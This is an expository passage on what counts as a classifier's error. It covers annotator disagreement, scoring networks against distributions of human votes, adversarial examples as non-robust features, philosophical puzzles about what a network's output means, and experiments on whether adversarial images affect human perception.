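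Classes are not numbers, so Chew and colleagues apply the sum to a hidden scale and convert the result into a probability of giving the correct label. With the S-shaped logistic curve, the same loss of concentration lowers that probability more on a hard item than on an easy one. A drop of one unit on the hidden scale might lower the chance of a correct label from 98% to 95% on an easy item, but from 73% to 50% on a hard one.

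In this model, both $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend only on the item, so the labels alone cannot separate them. If every radiologist mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one, their labels look just like those for an obviously benign tumour. To find $\mu_j$, a researcher has to use outside evidence or assume that the consensus is right.

Chew and colleagues also extend the model to tasks where people may have different truths, by replacing $\mu_j$ with

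$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how annotator $i$ interprets item $j$. Two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, each giving the same answer every time and standing by it later. Neither has made an error by their own standard. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it does make errors by their own standard.

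They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators also explained their answers in writing. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. When they instead counted an error only if an annotator later rejected their own explanation, error rates varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05), and errors were somewhat less common on ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their answers to these items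 even when others disagreed. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Someone with a consistent misunderstanding would also stand by their answer, so standing by it does not make it true. The researchers counted an item as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the link between ambiguity and departures from the consensus is partly a result of that definition.

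Chew and colleagues' own test for individual truths also gave an unclear result. It requires differences between label writers, and between particular pairs of writer and reviewer, to be much larger than differences between items. The variances were 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairs, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how readily reviewers accepted labels in general, which may only reflect how strict they were. All the figures for differences between people are rough because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared training or a shared rule of thumb could explain why some pairs agreed more. They also think that a single truth may be a reasonable assumption for recognising objects or digits.

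### Classes that rest on usage

An obvious objection to this view is that many everyday classes have no independent truth for people to estimate. For example, no hidden fact about a stool with a low back determines whether it is a chair. If the true label is just what people call the object, this view becomes the same as the view that people set the standard.

Research on peer review shows how easily one can assume a hidden truth. Ishida and colleagues estimated yearly Bayes errors of 6.8% to 9.6% for acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ushio and colleagues made similar estimates and describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. But the "truth" in both datasets is the conference's decision. The figures therefore measure how hard it is to predict that decision from the reviewers' scores, not whether the accepted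 papers were good, unless "good" is defined as accepted by the conference.

People can still make mistakes about a class that is defined by usage, for example when they glance at an object in a hurry. $\mu_j$ can be the answer that a community would settle on with a clear view and enough time, and the error terms account for the difference between that answer and a single label. A network is therefore wrong about a chair if it disagrees with everybody's considered answer, but not necessarily if it disagrees with one stored label, which may itself be mistaken.

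Other classes depend on both usage and facts. People use the word "fox" for a certain group of animals, but whether a particular animal belongs to that group depends on its ancestry. If the animal in case A was a dog with a fox-like coat, the network was right and the half of the crowd who chose "fox" were wrong, however carefully they looked. Someone who thinks people set the standard could answer that the task was to name what the picture looks like, not the animal that was photographed. The two tasks can have different correct answers for the same photograph, so a tester has to choose between them before counting errors.

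## The view that there is no single human answer

No record or test can settle whether a dog in a photograph is happy. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave five people a caption about a dog playing with a football and asked whether it followed that the dog was happy. Two said it did, because a dog at play is most likely happy. Three said the caption left the question open, because it is hard to tell with a dog. When the same five people later saw the photograph, each gave the same answer. Neither group seems to have made a mistake.

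Researchers call this human label variation, a term from the computational linguist Barbara Plank. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), Gruber, Alber and colleagues use it for plausible differences between people's labels, which arise because the task is subjective or the item is ambiguous, and not for errors. They add that labels also differ on tasks that researchers traditionally considered objective, such as marking the parts of speech in a sentence.

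If competent people differ, the human judge is a distribution of answers, such as 52% "fox" and 48% "dog". The definition by Huang and colleagues allows this because its judge $\mathcal{H}$ returns a score for every class, but taking the argmax keeps only the most popular answer.

### A split of 26 to 24

Suppose 50 people classify a photograph of a distant animal, and 26 choose "fox" and 24 choose "dog". If the most common answer counts as correct, a network that answers "dog" has made an error, although 48% of the people gave the same answer.

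The verdict is also unstable. If 52% of the wider population would choose "fox", a fresh sample of 50 people would produce a majority for "dog" about 34% of the time and a tie about 11% of the time. A tester would have to ask roughly 1,700 people to get a majority for "fox" 95% of the time. A sample that large would make the verdict repeatable, but 48% of the population would still choose "dog".

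Close splits occur in real data too. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reprints a pair in which the first sentence describes boats that experienced pilots guide quietly through the water, and the second states that these boats lack experienced pilots. The votes were 48 for "contradicts", 45 for "neither" and 7 for "follows".

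The most popular answers tied on 28 of the 3,113 pairs that Choi analysed, so those pairs have no single top class to compare with a network's. The full set is more contested than most, because its pairs were chosen for ChaosNLI from those on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

### Scoring against a distribution

Instead of comparing top classes, a tester can measure how far the network's scores are from people's answers. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

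$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of people who chose class $c$ and $q_c$ is the network's score for that class, on a scale where the scores sum to 1. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It becomes large when the network gives almost no weight to a class that many people chose.

The table applies it to three made-up networks and the photograph that split people 26 to 24.

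| | Fox | Dog | Argmax verdict | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.52 | 0.48 | | |
| Network K | 0.55 | 0.45 | Correct | 0.002 |
| Network L | 0.99 | 0.01 | Correct | 1.52 |
| Network M | 0.45 | 0.55 | Error | 0.010 |

The argmax rule treats K and L the same, because both answer "fox". For K, the divergence is $0.52\ln(0.52/0.55)+0.48\ln(0.48/0.45)$, or about 0.002. For L it is 1.52, because L assigns very little probability to an answer that almost half the people gave. Only M makes an error under the argmax rule, yet its divergence is about 150 times smaller than L's.

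Many studies report the cross-entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln q_c$, which equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on how divided the people are. For this photograph that term is 0.69, so even a network that matched people perfectly would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. The two measures rank networks in the same order on the same images.

### Fifty votes per photograph

The crowd votes that Olmo, Ishida and their colleagues reused come from the CIFAR-10H dataset, presented in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). The paper was an early demonstration of training and testing image classifiers on the full spread of people's answers. Each participant sorted 200 pictures into ten classes, such as "deer", "frog" and "truck". Every 20 trials, an obvious picture tested whether the participant was paying attention.

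Peterson and colleagues chose pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels partly because people seldom disagree about sharp ones. The votes therefore mostly reflect what people can make out in a blurred picture and, to a lesser extent, their differing ideas of what a deer is.

Networks trained in the usual way, with one label per picture, did not reproduce this uncertainty. Of the eight that Peterson and colleagues tested, the most advanced, Shake-Shake, had a cross-entropy of 0.09 against the ordinary labels but 0.60 against people's votes, and three of the others came closer to the votes. Part of the 0.60 is unavoidable because the votes were divided. But further training on vote shares reduced the network's cross-entropy to 0.26 on pictures outside the training set, so the unavoidable part is at most 0.26. Further training on the same pictures with single labels reduced it only to 0.51.

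Training on votes also made the networks slightly more accurate by the ordinary standard. When Peterson and colleagues trained the eight networks from scratch, average accuracy on other pictures from the same collection was 84.5% with vote shares and 83.5% with single labels. On a harder set, in which gazelles counted as "deer" and zebras as "horse", average accuracy was 51.4% with vote shares and 49.4% with single labels.

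Some of the benefit may not depend on people's votes. The researchers also tried mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels without using any votes. On a set of new photographs, mixup gave a lower cross-entropy than training on vote shares for two of the eight networks and a higher one for the other six. Training on vote shares gave little protection against a strong adversarial attack, which cut accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for networks trained on single labels.

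### Captions, photographs and videos

More recent studies use tasks on which people disagree for reasons other than blur. Riedler and colleagues had 21 students and researchers judge 225 statements, first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. The same five people judged each statement both times. They marked each statement as definitely true, definitely false or neither, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

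| Votes of the five people | Captions | Photographs | Confidence, captions | Confidence, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 105 | 92 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 68 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 39 | 46 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 11 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 8 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

Confidence was only slightly lower where people disagreed, which suggests that many splits were between people who were each fairly sure of their answer. Vote counts alone cannot show this, because 50 unsure people could produce the same 26–24 split as two groups of confident people.

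Disagreement rose for 85 statements and fell for 63 when people saw the photograph that a caption described. One caption mentioned only a man, a gun and a dog, and all five people agreed that it did not settle whether a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, two answered "definitely false" because the man was shooting, not posing. One answered "definitely true" because the man was hunting and the dog was behaving like a hunting dog, and the other two were still undecided.

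Riedler and colleagues gave the same tasks to 13 openly available models with 2 to 27 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The models matched the majority answer for 70% to 91% of the captions but only 45% to 62% of the photographs. They did worse where people disagreed more. But even when all five people agreed, the models were less accurate on photographs than on captions, so human disagreement does not explain the whole gap.

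The researchers also compared the models' scores with the full set of votes. To match people, the closest model would have had to move an average of 19% of its probability to other answers for captions, and 39% for photographs. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's uncertainty. The typical rank correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs, where 1 would mean that models and people ranked the examples in the same order of uncertainty.

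These comparisons are rough because five votes is a small sample. If a population is evenly split, five people chosen at random will all agree one time in 16. The statements also weren't typical, since the researchers picked ones originally labelled "neither".

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used different scores for questions on which people agree and questions on which they do not. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to a 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. The table shows how much the annotators agreed on each question, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

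| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the post political? | 0.81 |
| Is it about Saxony or its election? | 0.74 |
| Is it mainly meant to entertain? | 0.55 |
| Is it intolerant? | 0.48 |
| Does it encourage reflection? | 0.38 |

For the first two questions, Ruiz and colleagues scored models against the majority answer. For the others, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of annotators who answered "yes", so a lower score is better.

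Larger models did not always do better on the contested questions. Two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion weights, were equally good at recognising political posts, but the smaller one did better on intolerance, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.31. In the Qwen 2.5 VL family, a model with 7 billion weights also beat one with 72 billion on intolerance, with a score of 0.12 against 0.20, but the largest model did best on the other two contested questions. The evidence that size can hurt therefore comes mainly from one question. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them overconfident, but they did not test this.

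### Separating variation from error

Some votes are wrong, and scoring against a distribution treats them like any others. Suppose 49 people label a clear picture of a frog correctly and one clicks "airplane" by accident. A network that gives "frog" 0.9999 and "airplane" 0.0001 is right, but its divergence is 0.086, nearly nine times that of network M. To score perfectly, it would have to give "airplane" 0.02. CIFAR-10H probably contains such accidental votes, because Peterson and colleagues kept every participant who got at least 75% of the obvious pictures right.

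Ignorance can also look like a difference of opinion. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, the five annotators disagreed about the statement that two pitbulls were snarling at each other. When they saw the photograph, two accepted the statement, two rejected it and one was undecided. A dog's breed is a matter of fact, so at least two of them were wrong.

Gruber and colleagues point out that people can easily argue in a circle, inferring that a task is subjective because labels vary and then accepting the variation as legitimate because the task is subjective. Avoiding this requires evidence other than the labels.

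The 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues used for their statistical model of annotator error come from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a project designed to supply such evidence. Four annotators could give each pair more than one label, with a reason for each label. In a second round, they reviewed all the labels and reasons. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it stood by their own reason in that round.

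One pair concerned the price of newspaper preprints, which might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each according to the first sentence and can be as high as $5 according to the second. One annotator chose "contradicts" because the first sentence mentions cents, not $5, but rejected this reason in the second round. The label is therefore an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason. Two annotators had chosen "neither" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and both stood by that.

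By this test, 129 of the 878 labels on the 500 pairs were errors, or about 15%. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement was not error in this sense. Agreement among the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels and reasons rejected by the same annotators who had given them. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted, but removing unpopular answers should raise agreement whether or not the answers are wrong.

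A second round takes a lot of time (about 15 hours per annotator in this case), so the researchers also tried methods of finding the errors without asking the people who had made them. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of the top 100 were errors.

| Ranking method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 15 |
| Fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers | 35 |
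| GPT-4, a language model that also read the reasons | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

Even the best method in the table was wrong about more than half of the labels it ranked as most suspicious. For all three methods that beat random order, most of the false alarms were on pairs with more than one valid answer. An unusual but reasonable reading is hard to distinguish from a mistake without asking the person who gave it.

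Going back to that person is not fully reliable either. Other annotators rejected 92 "neither" labels that the people who assigned them still defended, and the test cannot show who was right.

Choi's results give little support to the idea that people disagree about sentences mainly because they misunderstand logical words such as "not", "few" and "most". Choi used a program, which made some mistakes, to find these words in ChaosNLI. They explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between sentence pairs. In the pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had checked, the words also made no detectable difference to the share of errors.

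Another way to tell lasting differences from slips is to try to predict them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images of digits that were ambiguous to networks, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They collected 116,715 answers to 19,943 of these images from 246 people, after excluding 154 others who did badly on check questions. Training a network on the group's answers raised the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.08 to 0.74.

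Wei and colleagues then trained a separate version of the network for each person on some of that person's answers and tested it on other answers from the same person. Accuracy rose by about another 5% on average, and by some amount for 241 of the 246 people. Random slips could not be predicted this way, so people seem to have stable habits in how they read an unclear digit, although those habits may still be bad.

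### Where a single answer is still defensible

For many everyday pictures, it makes little difference whether a tester uses a single answer or a distribution of human answers. Peterson and colleagues found most of the human uncertainty in about 30% of their pictures, even though the pictures were tiny. Gruber and colleagues expect little legitimate variation when people tell cats from dogs, and think more of the disagreement comes from errors and poor images. People also mostly agree on ordinary handwritten digits, and Wei and colleagues had to generate unusual ones to divide them. A tester can reasonably use a single label for a clear photograph of one familiar object, but a photograph of several objects may have several correct labels.

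A single answer is also defensible when the question is factual, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or what breed a dog is, however much people disagree. If radiologists split 26–24 over a scan, it is hard to read, and it might be reasonable for a network to give the two diagnoses similar scores. But a network that confidently gave the correct diagnosis would be better than one whose scores matched the radiologists' votes.

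The case for a distribution of human answers is strongest for questions such as whether a post is intolerant, where no fact is available to settle the question and people can defend different answers. A platform still has to either remove the post or leave it up. If 48% of people find it intolerant, the argmax rule gives the answer "no", because it sets the threshold at half. The platform could choose a lower threshold if it thought leaving up an intolerant post was worse than removing a harmless one.

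## The view that a network can classify differently without being mistaken

The network in the earlier cat and dog example used background colour as well as shape, which Wang and colleagues count as a weakness. But the background did separate cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, and the network was trained only for accuracy. On the fourth view, the network has found a real pattern, and its answers look wrong only because people sort animals by shape.

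The best evidence for this view is an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained networks on pictures whose labels nearly all looked wrong to people, and the networks then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image is. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, written $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

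$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to match when an adversary makes the most damaging allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, which researchers usually keep so small that people barely notice them. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust.

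Suppose a network can use two features, each scored $+1$ or $-1$. The first is a shape that matches the label on 80% of photographs, so its usefulness is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. No allowed change can alter the shape, so its robust usefulness is also 0.6. The second is a faint pattern in the pixels that matches the label on 90% of photographs, so its usefulness is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. But a small allowed change can reverse the pattern on any photograph, so in the worst case it never matches the label, and its robust usefulness is $-1$. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness, so it favours the pattern.

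Whether a feature is non-robust depends on which changes to the input are allowed, and people decide that, so Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. In a simplified task with two bell-shaped clusters of data, they prove that a network's vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the measure of distance that suits the data and the one that limits the adversary. Wang and colleagues had attributed vulnerability to a similar mismatch, between the network's measure of distance and a person's.

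### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take each training photograph, for instance of a dog, and pick a target class, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network classifies the picture as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
4. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
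5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their usual labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues picked each picture's target at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat" and every cat a "bird". They used CIFAR-10, the ten-class set of tiny pictures for which Peterson and colleagues gathered crowd votes, and Restricted ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

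| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because the visible shapes in those training pictures were misleading. A network that learned from the shapes would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned from the patterns that the small changes introduced, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

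Gabriel Goh found that, in the random version, any faint traces of cat shapes added by the changes could account for only a small amount of accuracy. Such traces are an even less likely explanation for the fixed version, where learning from the visible shapes would lead the network to the wrong answer. The new network may also have copied ways of classifying from the first one, which had learned from correct labels, but these would help with new photographs only if they matched something in those photographs.

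The result also supports the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that one adversarial example can fool several networks because those networks learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered pictures made with a single network. Adversarial examples made for that single network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered pictures.

In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove such features from the training pictures. They started with a network that they had trained to resist attacks. For each original picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until this network's last layer of features responded to it as it did to the original. Any feature that the resistant network ignored should then have told a new network nothing about the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate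 and much harder to fool, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training procedure. (Networks can also become too resistant, and ignore changes that matter to people.)

Some adversarial examples seem to be bugs. Preetum Nakkiran built some that fool one network but not others, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify well. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features.

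A network's answer can still be wrong when it relies on a pattern that usually accompanies cats. The pattern is good evidence of a cat, but it misleads when it appears in an altered photograph of a dog. The experiment refutes the idea that the network has only memorised noise, but "cat" is still the wrong answer if the question is which animal stood in front of the camera.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

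A pattern can help with prediction without belonging to the thing that people want to know about. The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes this point about non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He argues that researchers have been too quick to sort these features into signal (real properties of the subject) and noise (random variation). The features could also be artefacts, which arise when a subject interacts with the method used to record or process it.

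A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. Its row of bright discs shows where the sun was, but the discs were not in the sky. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When an engineer adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner describes a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through a forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. He had no auras anywhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

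However, a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose of the image. A lens flare usually spoils a photograph, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted flares in his first *Star Trek* film. Buckner concludes that scientists should judge such features case by case, and he suggests some ways to do it.

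One way to tell whether a feature is real or an artifact is to find out what produces it. Early image-generating networks left checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to the step size of one operation and could then reduce. Another way is triangulation, which means asking the same question by several very different methods. A feature that turns up under all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a test of this kind to non-robust features, examining them under other ways of training, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels. The paper's title states its conclusion.

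Buckner's last suggestion is to intervene. Migraine medication would remove the aura and leave the forest as it was, which shows that the aura is not part of the forest. If scientists could use a pattern in a protein to control how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real, even if nobody could grasp it intuitively.

This test is harder to apply to photographs. Editing a picture of a cat does not change the cat, whether the edit alters a faint pattern or the cat's ears. A better test might be to photograph the same cats with different cameras. If the pattern vanished with a new camera, it would have come from the camera and not from the cats.

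Buckner also doubts that there is usually a fact about what an adversarial image "really" shows, since it is created only to make people and networks disagree. This seems right for a pattern generated from scratch, but less convincing for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, because the animal in front of the camera was a dog.

### What the network's class means

A mistake also requires the network's answer to mean something that can be false. Suppose the output unit for "cat" responds strongly to cats and to certain altered dogs. One description is that the unit means "cat" and its responses to the altered dogs are errors. Another is that it means "cat or altered dog" and has made no errors.

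Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to work by Jerry Fodor in 1984 and gives the example of a mental state caused by dogs and, in poor light, by foxes. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox", and nobody can mistake a fox for a dog. People do make such mistakes, so something other than a list of causes must determine the meaning.

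*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that an internal state of a network can represent a property only if it could also misrepresent that property. Its example is a network that almost always tracks whether two things are the same. When the relevant part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents them, and this may help to explain why the network gives the wrong label. But this description depends on the assumption that the state means "same" and not "same, or different in this particular way".

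The simplest way to fix the meaning of a network's output is to refer to the human judge. The sign "%" means "per cent" because people use it that way, and philosophers call this kind of meaning derived. An output unit gets its meaning similarly, when developers write "cat" beside its position in a list and train the network on pictures that people have labelled as cats. Classifying an altered picture of a dog as "cat" is then an error, because the people who supplied the word would not use it there. In the definition by Huang and colleagues, the human judge $\mathcal{H}$ therefore both gives the classes their meaning and determines whether the network's answers are correct.

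Other theories try to do without the judge:

- Normal conditions. A class means whatever triggers it in normal circumstances, which would exclude specially altered pictures. But the class could then just as well mean "cat in an unaltered photograph". Someone also has to say what is normal, much as users of the definition by Huang and colleagues have to say which inputs are legitimate.
- Function. A state means what it has the job of detecting. Older versions of this theory relied on evolution, which networks lack. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, favour a version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which learning and design can also give a state its function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) likewise draws on function to explain how the states of AI systems can have meaning.
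- One-way dependence. This was Fodor's own answer. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause those thoughts even if foxes did not.

Non-robust features are a problem for the theory based on function. Training rewarded the network for answering "cat" to pictures labelled "cat", and in those pictures the cats and the faint pattern occurred together. A unit that detected cats could have earned nearly the same reward as one that detected the pattern, so the training history alone does not show whether the unit's function was to detect cats or the pattern. The developers wanted a detector of cats, but using their wishes to decide the unit's function makes the standard for error depend on a human judge again.

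The one-way dependence theory implies more clearly that the unit means "cat" and that classifying an altered dog as a cat is an error. Many altered dogs trigger "cat" because they share a pattern with cats, while networks trained to resist attacks can recognise cats without responding to the alteration. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution to the disjunction problem is generally accepted.

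Similarity between networks also doesn't settle what their states mean. Landau and Keren discuss claims that large networks converge on one picture of reality because they come to treat the same inputs as alike. Networks that share a pattern of response could still make the same errors. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance resemblance, and that much of the reported similarity disappeared when they corrected for this.

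A defender of the fourth view could stop using the human word for the network's category. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that some researchers use "semantics" for any way in which a network divides up the world, whether or not people can understand it. The unit might then stand for "pictures with this pattern", and an altered dog would belong in that category. This makes the network's answer true, but it doesn't answer the user's question, so someone who wants to know if there is a cat in the picture still gets the wrong information.

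### How people respond to altered images

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. If people could not detect these features at all, networks and people would be using different evidence, which would fit the fourth view. Several experiments have tested whether adversarial changes affect people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once. They gave the networks an extra first layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. Then 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes were fairly large, up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 255, but people with unlimited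 time generally still recognised the original animal.

People were less accurate on the altered pictures, but this could simply mean that the changes had spoiled them. As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped changes were just as strong, but they altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the unflipped changes than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

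In another condition, neither answer offered was correct. People might see a picture of an airplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

A critic could ask whether altering a picture of a cat had fooled people or had turned it into a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues answer that people with enough time still saw the original class, so the picture's true class had not changed. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the human label for the unaltered picture. They also admit that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels.

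Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images that other researchers had designed only to mislead networks. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and, in seven of the eight experiments, asked them to guess those answers. They recruited 400 people for the last experiment and 200 for each of the others.

| Images | Options | People above chance | Images above chance |
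|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 100% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
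| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages show how many people or images were above chance, but not how far above. In the first experiment, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 48 labels, guessing would match the network's label about 2% of the time, so a participant could beat chance and still disagree with the network on most images. A more informative figure is that the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Dujmović and colleagues later argued that the agreement was weak and depended on the choice of images and the experiment's design.

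The altered patches and patterns in these images were also mostly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher changes spread thinly over every pixel, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network called a gibbon. They suspect that people would fail because of the limits of the human eye, not because they have a different idea of what a gibbon looks like. Thinly spread changes are closer to the ones that Ilyas and colleagues used, so people's success with visible patterns is weak evidence about non-robust features.

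Veerabadran and colleagues tested much subtler changes, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered by an algorithm towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. The researchers asked them to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the clearer picture.

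The effect was real but small. With changes of at most 2 steps, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four strengths of change, people were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. Two related experiments, with nearly 400 people each, also found small effects in the direction that the networks predicted. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to some of the same fine statistical regularities in photographs.

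### What a forced choice can show

Someone who has to choose between "cat" and "truck" cannot answer "omelette". A result above 50% shows that the picture contains some information that favours one option and that people can use, but not that anybody saw a cat.

The test is also very sensitive. If people respond to the change on a share $s$ of trials and guess on the rest, they will choose the favoured picture on $s+(1-s)/2$ of the trials. A result of 52% then corresponds to $s=4\%$, and the network's 85.3% to about 71%. The 52% could equally come from a slight preference for the favoured picture on every trial, and lapses of attention would pull it towards 50%. Under either reading, the change influences people far less than it influences the network.

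The definition of erroneous behaviour depends only on a person's first choice, which such a small influence need not change. For example, an observer shown a picture of an omelette might score "omelette" at 0.978, "cat" at 0.012 and "truck" at 0.010. If forced to choose between "cat" and "truck" in proportion to these scores, the observer would pick "cat" about 55% of the time. A large enough experiment would detect this preference, even though the observer has almost no doubt that the picture shows an omelette. A network that answers "cat" still makes an error under the definition.

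Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A standard classifier cannot express this difference because it must always name a class, so its "bagel" for a yellow blob may mean only that no other label fits better. This reading is less convincing when the network reports high confidence. For the experiments with altered photographs and 3D objects, the researchers selected images on which the network's confidence in the wrong class was above 75% and 95% respectively.

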